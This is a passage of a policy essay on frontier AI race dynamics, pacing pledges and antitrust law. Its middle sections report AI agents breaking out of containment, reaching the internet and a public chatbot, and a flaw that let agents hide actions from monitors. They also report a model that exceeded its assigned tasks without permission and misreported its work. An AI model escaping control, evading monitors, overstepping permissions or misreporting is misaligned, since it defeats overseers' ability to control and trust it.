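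The labs could end the contest by all publishing their capability findings at once. Nobody could get ahead, and in the model they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs would keep some findings private or publish them late, and foreign rivals could use them too. The model also defines catastrophe as a failure to control AI, so it leaves out criminals who might misuse the published findings.

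The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much by going faster. It could still reduce the danger. If audits led every lab to spend 25 percent on safety, the labs would raise their research share to 75 percent, but the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 percent, slightly lower than when one lab almost stops its research. The model can't show whether the audits would lead companies to spend more on safety.

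### How far to trust the numbers

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes them as illustrative, so they are not estimates of what will happen. He also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, then works out how strong the contest must be to make them do so. The model therefore can't show that real companies race this hard, or that competition for a prize is the reason.

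The results change if AI is less dangerous. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, and the contest explains 44 percent of the difference on average instead of 65 percent. When the chance is below about 12 percent, no contest, however strong, would make the labs settle on the assumed 50 percent. In surveys of AI researchers, the median estimates of the chance of a catastrophe are 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates aren't conditional on a rapid takeoff, though, and would probably be higher if they were.

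The two papers also disagree about voluntary agreements. Under Gan's assumptions, a joint pledge to go slowly would fail, because each lab would gain by breaking it. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can keep such an agreement if the danger is high enough. The difference comes largely from whether companies can respond when a rival speeds up, as real companies can if they find out in time. Gan's labs can't, because they choose only once, like the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

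### OpenAI's two training pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also attributes the pause to early evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might reach the company's highest danger level for cybersecurity. For two weeks OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued.

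OpenAI also slowed the release of Astra on 7 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing the release of one of its own models because of the model's cyber abilities. Astra came out in September, so any delay probably lasted only weeks.

The company said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar figure. It did estimate that for every 100 units of computing power used to run the models it monitors, it uses roughly 20 more to monitor them. Unlike a pause, monitoring is ongoing, and a rival that monitors its models less can use the difference for research.

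The second pause followed another escape on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot during training. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, monitoring software raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. In August OpenAI had said its staff should pause such activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

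OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before training resumed.

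The tests may have helped people outside the company too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the tests led OpenAI to a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that popular web software uses. An attacker could have used the flaw to run code on other people's computers. In a separate review, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses inside OpenAI, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the patches.

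These benefits did not depend on whether any rival slowed down. If OpenAI's agents can escape and attack strangers, OpenAI reduces that danger by containing them, whatever Anthropic or Google does. The pauses therefore fit the view that each company owes outsiders protection from its own systems. They are less relevant to dangers that a rival's equally capable model would create anyway.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

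In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. This was a different model from the one that had escaped on 20 September. In tests, Astra sometimes went beyond its assigned task without asking permission, and it did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

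The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model for safety reasons. The decision is clearer evidence of restraint than a late safety report would be, because OpenAI gave up a product that was nearly ready. But paying customers would have noticed some of the faults, so the decision also fits Zuckerberg's argument that the market rewards this kind of safety.

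OpenAI had other new products to sell. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that it had launched two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, only a week earlier. By TecAdmin's dates, GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, about two to seven weeks after the shelved model's planned release and about a week after the new flagships from Anthropic and Google. Parekh still rated OpenAI level with Anthropic in late November, so OpenAI had evidently kept its place among the leaders despite the decision, though it may have lost sales.

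### Why these cases settle little

Nobody can observe what OpenAI or its rivals would have done without the pauses. OpenAI paused after alarming incidents, which could have made other companies more careful even if OpenAI had not paused. Sales figures wouldn't separate the sales lost because of the pauses from those lost because the incidents damaged OpenAI's reputation.

It is just as hard to tell whether anyone followed OpenAI's example. Zuckerberg attributed Meta's delay of Muse only to work on that model. In September Amodei and Altman both supported a slower pace for the industry, and by late November Anthropic was pausing the release of advanced models, according to Scripps News. Anthropic may have been responding to OpenAI, its own test results or public pressure.

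The pauses, which lasted 25 days in total, were also too short to test the fear that a company that slows down will lose the race. Under the contest formula in Gan's model, a lab's chance of winning the prize would fall from 33.3 to 32 percent if it finished 25 days behind two equal rivals. OpenAI's survival is therefore weak evidence about what would happen to a company that waited three months before every release, let alone one that almost stopped its research.

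Rivals' continued releases don't prove that restraint failed, because the rivals might slow down only after catching up, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing pattern. Testing whether real companies behave this way would require a clear leader that paused long enough for a rival to catch up, and a rival whose training outsiders could see.

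## How rivals could assure one another, and what the law allows

A company willing to slow down alongside its rivals needs to know whether they have slowed down. A promise from a rival's chief executive is weak evidence, because a company that intended to race could make the same promise. A better arrangement would set a limit clear enough for everyone to recognise a violation, provide for inspections of the companies, penalise violations, and cover every competitor that could overtake the companies that slowed down.

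Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, worked out when AI companies are likely to cooperate on safety. All three were at OpenAI at the time. In their model, a company gets *a* if it and its rival both develop AI responsibly, *b* if it does so alone, *c* if only its rival does, and *d* if neither does. If *p* is the chance that the rival will cooperate, the company does better by cooperating when

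*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Five factors make this more likely:

- High trust: the company thinks its rival will probably cooperate, so *p* is high.
- Shared upside: both gain a lot from mutual cooperation, so *a* is high.
- Low exposure: a company that cooperates alone loses little, so *b* is not very low.
- Low advantage: a company gains little by exploiting a cooperative rival, so *c* is low.
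- Shared downside: mutual carelessness is bad for both, so *d* is low.

In the assurance game described earlier, *a* is 4, *b* is 1, *c* is 3 and *d* is 2, and a company should wait if *p* is above one half. Raising *a* by one point lowers that threshold to one third, and raising *b* by half a point does the same. In this example, protecting a company against being left behind lowers the threshold more than an equal increase in the reward for mutual restraint. Inspectors can provide some of that protection, because a company that learns quickly of a rival's breach can stop waiting.

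Askell and colleagues point out that companies can cooperate on safety while still competing on research. They also compare two American schemes in which an industry regulates itself. Experts generally think that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants, has worked better than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. This may be because the institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the scheme and punish violations.

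### What the companies promised in 2026

On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". When the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it, 1,324 people had signed, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it as companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories acknowledged no company could slow down alone without losing ground to rivals, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording.

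The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The letter is some evidence that many people inside the companies would prefer mutual restraint, but it did not propose a limit or commit the signatories to anything.

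Amodei went further on 12 September in the first part of his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, describes the three steps he proposed. First, each company would give outside evaluators, from organisations such as METR, much the same access as employees. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety rules and would report incidents as they happened. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on checkpoints. For example, a model that could break into software at a certain success rate would have to pass specified safety tests before its maker developed it further. The companies might also limit the computing power used for training, or the use of AI to improve AI. Finally, governments, including undemocratic ones, would agree on limits and inspections.

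Only the checkpoints and the international agreement would limit speed. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei compares these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. But METR can only report what it finds, while bank supervisors answer to an authority that can punish a bank.

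By early December, the companies had made the most progress on outside evaluation. Anthropic had hired Accenture, and METR and Redwood Research had examined OpenAI's defences. Anthropic's own framework on pace was due in January. Accenture is less independent than a bank supervisor because Anthropic pays it. Government testers don't have that conflict of interest. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate early versions of their models, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Those tests happen before public release, but they may come too late to reveal the hidden internal progress that makes restraint harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

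In the White House Accord of 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to monitor what their models can do, have an internal team make sure the controls work, hire an external auditor, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. As *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* notes, the Accord sets no penalties and does not require the companies to publish their audits. An unpublished audit can still make a company safer, but it can't reassure a rival that never sees the result. No Chinese developer signed the Accord.

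Companies that break the Accord may face a weak consequence from federal prosecutors. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) reports that on 3 December the Department of Justice announced guidance on how prosecutors will evaluate companies that build or use AI. The guidance emphasises monitoring and independent testing, so a company that neglected its audits might fare worse in an investigation. But it creates no new offence, and breaking the Accord is not in itself a crime.

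The United States and China also agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI, and the American government announced a channel for discussing AI incidents. This is the only one of the four arrangements that directly involves China's government. Such a channel could prevent one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit what either country's companies may build or allow anyone to inspect them.

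### Why a safety agreement can be illegal

The checkpoints would give companies the clearest assurance, but they also carry the greatest legal risk. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. As Holland & Knight explain, courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and limits on output, as illegal per se, whatever their effects. Courts judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. An agreement to develop AI more slowly could count as a limit on output.

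Even under the rule of reason, companies might not be able to defend a pause on safety grounds. The main obstacle is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead to inferior work and endanger the public. The Court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It held that the rule of reason tests whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, and does not allow the defence that competition itself is unreasonable.

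The trial court had not decided whether competitive bidding was dangerous, because the answer would not have changed the outcome. AI companies could therefore lose an antitrust case even if they proved that a joint pause would save lives. The rule makes sense because almost any cartel can describe some harm that competition causes, and judges are poorly placed to decide which industries would be better off without it. Congress can make exceptions, which companies can't do for themselves.

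The engineers' rule was unusually broad, covering both simple and complicated projects and both experienced and inexperienced clients. The Court left the society free to seek a narrower rule against deceptively low bids, and accepted that ethical norms can sometimes promote competition. AI companies could use similar reasoning to defend a rule against misleading safety claims, because such a rule would help customers compare their products. An agreement on speed would be harder to defend this way.

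Under Heath's approach, companies should avoid both collusion and imposing risks on outsiders, and this case shows that the two duties can conflict. A company can meet both by finishing its own tests. But if the danger comes from how fast the whole industry is moving, the most effective remedy may be an agreement that Heath's rule against collusion seems to forbid.

### From shared findings to an agreed pause

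The table gives a rough grading of the risk under American law.

| What the companies do together | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Ask the government for a law that slows all of them | Very low |
| Share technical safety findings | Low |
| Develop common tests | Moderate |
| Agree not to release models that fail the tests | High |
| Agree to pause, or to limit computing power | Very high |

Companies may lobby together even for a law that would reduce competition. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that the Sherman Act does not prohibit joint appeals to the government, so the July letter carries little legal risk.

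The best precedent for sharing safety findings is a statement on cybersecurity that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission issued in 2014. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the agencies thought properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They meant technical details, such as the signs of an attack and how to defend against it, not prices, output or business plans. A company could similarly warn its rivals about a trick that makes chatbots explain how to build a weapon. It would take more legal risk by telling them that its next model, due in March, had failed a particular test, because that reveals an upcoming product and its release date. An independent body could collect the findings and remove such details before sharing the rest.

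Common tests can be useful, but companies can also use them against competitors. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article by aicentral that criticizes the leading companies, points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether a competitor's model meets it. Something similar happened in the United States in 1980, when makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wires, packed a meeting of the association that wrote the national safety code and voted down a proposal to permit plastic conduit. A plastic conduit maker sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to treat the vote as protected lobbying.

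Companies can reduce this risk by having independent experts write the tests and by letting smaller developers take part. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives companies limited protection. Courts must judge qualifying research ventures and standard-setting work under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government within 90 days of signing their agreement owe successful plaintiffs only their actual losses, rather than three times that amount.

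An agreement not to release models that fail safety tests is legally riskier, because each company gives up the right to decide for itself. It would still be easier to defend than a general pause, because a company could release its model as soon as it fixed the fault, and one with better safety methods would gain an advantage. Holland & Knight draws a similar contrast between companies that agree to slow down and companies that jointly fund safety research but set their own timetables.

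Even public support for a slowdown can lead to a lawsuit. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, AI subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that they accuse the companies of agreeing to slow AI development, and that they cite Amodei's call for "coordinated pacing" and other executives' endorsements of it. The subscribers accept that AI may be dangerous but argue that this doesn't make the alleged agreement lawful. They will have to prove that the companies agreed, since executives can reach the same opinion separately. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit could make company lawyers reluctant to approve lawful conversations about safety.

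### Whether companies need an exemption

*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei asked the government for an antitrust waiver so that frontier companies could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* calls the proposed waiver narrow, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. A waiver that covered only dangerous abilities, required officials to attend the discussions, and had an expiry date would give companies much less opportunity to protect their profits than a general right to slow down together.

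Officials have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work but offered to meet any frontier company with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety, and that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products. He is probably right that the law allows companies to share safety findings. But he is right that they don't need to coordinate only if each company can make its own product safe enough alone, which supporters of pacing doubt.

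Most of the antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One warned that industries have long presented anticompetitive standards as safety measures. Another argued that the 1978 decision may prevent officials from weighing safety against competition at all.

The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and began consulting on a replacement in February 2026. Woodward said in September that his department was considering guidance on AI safety. Companies can also describe a plan to the department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. Miller argues that existing routes give companies more room for joint safety work than one would think from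 the debate about a waiver.

Guidance commits only the agency that issues it. Courts may find it persuasive, but states and private plaintiffs can still sue. Informal approval from the government offers even less protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to raise prices, and held that officials' tacit approval would not have given them immunity. The companies that signed the White House Accord should therefore be careful when they meet to set standards, even though the president signed it too.

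European law is also an obstacle to an agreed slowdown. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists agreements that limit "technical development" among those it prohibits. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. But the Commission did not object to the companies' work on a standard filler neck for the cleaning-fluid tank. The case shows that companies can use an agreement about the pace of technology to avoid making their products safer.

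European law offers a possible defence that American law lacks. Companies can justify a restriction if it contributes to technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and doesn't eliminate competition. The Commission's 2023 guidelines recognise some benefits to society if the consumers in the market are among those who gain. AI users, like everyone else, would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe. The companies would still need to show that a less restrictive agreement could not achieve the same safety and, what may be harder, that a pause counts as progress.

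### Laws that bind every competitor

A law that binds every competitor avoids most of these problems. If a legislature requires three months of testing, each company complies separately and needs no agreement with its rivals. The government can also inspect and punish companies, which rivals can't do to one another.

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on makers of general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such risk. The makers must test their models, including with simulated attacks, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the company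 for refusing. These rules apply to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, but they do much less to cover models that a company develops only for its own use.

American states have required less. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, has similar requirements but usually allows 15 days to report an incident.

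None of these laws limits how fast a company may develop AI, as long as it does the required work. They may slow companies slightly by requiring work that some would have skipped, and the European power to withdraw a model could delay a dangerous product. They also give companies some assurance about safety, because each knows that its rivals face the same duties.

### What one company can pledge

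A company can give its rivals some assurance without a law or an agreement. It can publish which tests it planned, which it ran, how long they took and the results, including failures. Rivals would learn more from a record that covered several releases than from one good report. Publishing the record after each release would avoid revealing the company's future plans. The company can also give inspectors access to its unreleased models and let them report to a regulator without seeking its approval.

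A company can also promise to slow down if its rivals verifiably do the same. Suppose that two companies in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier both make this pledge, and that the payoffs build up evenly over a year. One cheats, and inspectors discover it after three months, so both race for the other nine. The cheater gets 4 for a quarter of the year and 2 for the rest, an average of 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would have got by keeping its pledge. The company that kept its pledge gets 1.75, only slightly less than the 2 it would have got by racing from the start.

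With these figures, the pledges and inspections turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. A company does better by waiting if it thinks the chance that its rival will keep its word is more than one in three. If the rival does wait, the company would gain more by cheating only if inspectors took more than six months to notice. This result depends on a company being unable to use the months before it is caught to gain a lasting lead.

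Inspectors will sometimes make mistakes. If one false alarm ends the arrangement, both companies may go back to racing for no good reason. Askell and colleagues note that some forgiveness can prevent a mistake from starting a cycle of distrust. A pledge could therefore give a rival two weeks to explain or correct an apparent breach, though this would also give a company that really is cheating two more weeks.

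A conditional pledge carries some legal risk, because a promise to slow down if a rival does can look like an offer to collude. In 2004 the head of Valassis, an American printer of advertising inserts, told investors on a public call how his company would end a price war with its only competitor. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an invitation to collude, and the company settled in 2006. An AI company would be wise to ask for a business review letter before it makes a pledge that depends on its competitors' release dates.

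Even a company that wants an excuse for racing can say that it would slow down if others did. A real pledge specifies beforehand how much the company will slow down, which rivals must do the same, and who will decide whether they have. Once those rivals have slowed down, the company must too, even if it is about to take the lead. Anthropic's promise to contain catastrophic risk once all its competitors have done so partly takes this form, but it lets Anthropic judge whether they have and requires every competitor with a highly capable model to act first.

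If every company waits for the others to act first, none of them will. Countries faced the same problem in protecting the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol was to take effect only after at least eleven countries, together accounting for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it. This meant that no country had to make cuts alone. AI companies could similarly make their pledges start on the same day, once an independent body confirmed that all the serious competitors had signed. Such an arrangement would come close to an agreed pause, so companies in the United States would probably need Congress to authorise it. Until the pledges took effect, each company could still finish the safety tests on its own models, and it should not make those tests conditional on what the others do.
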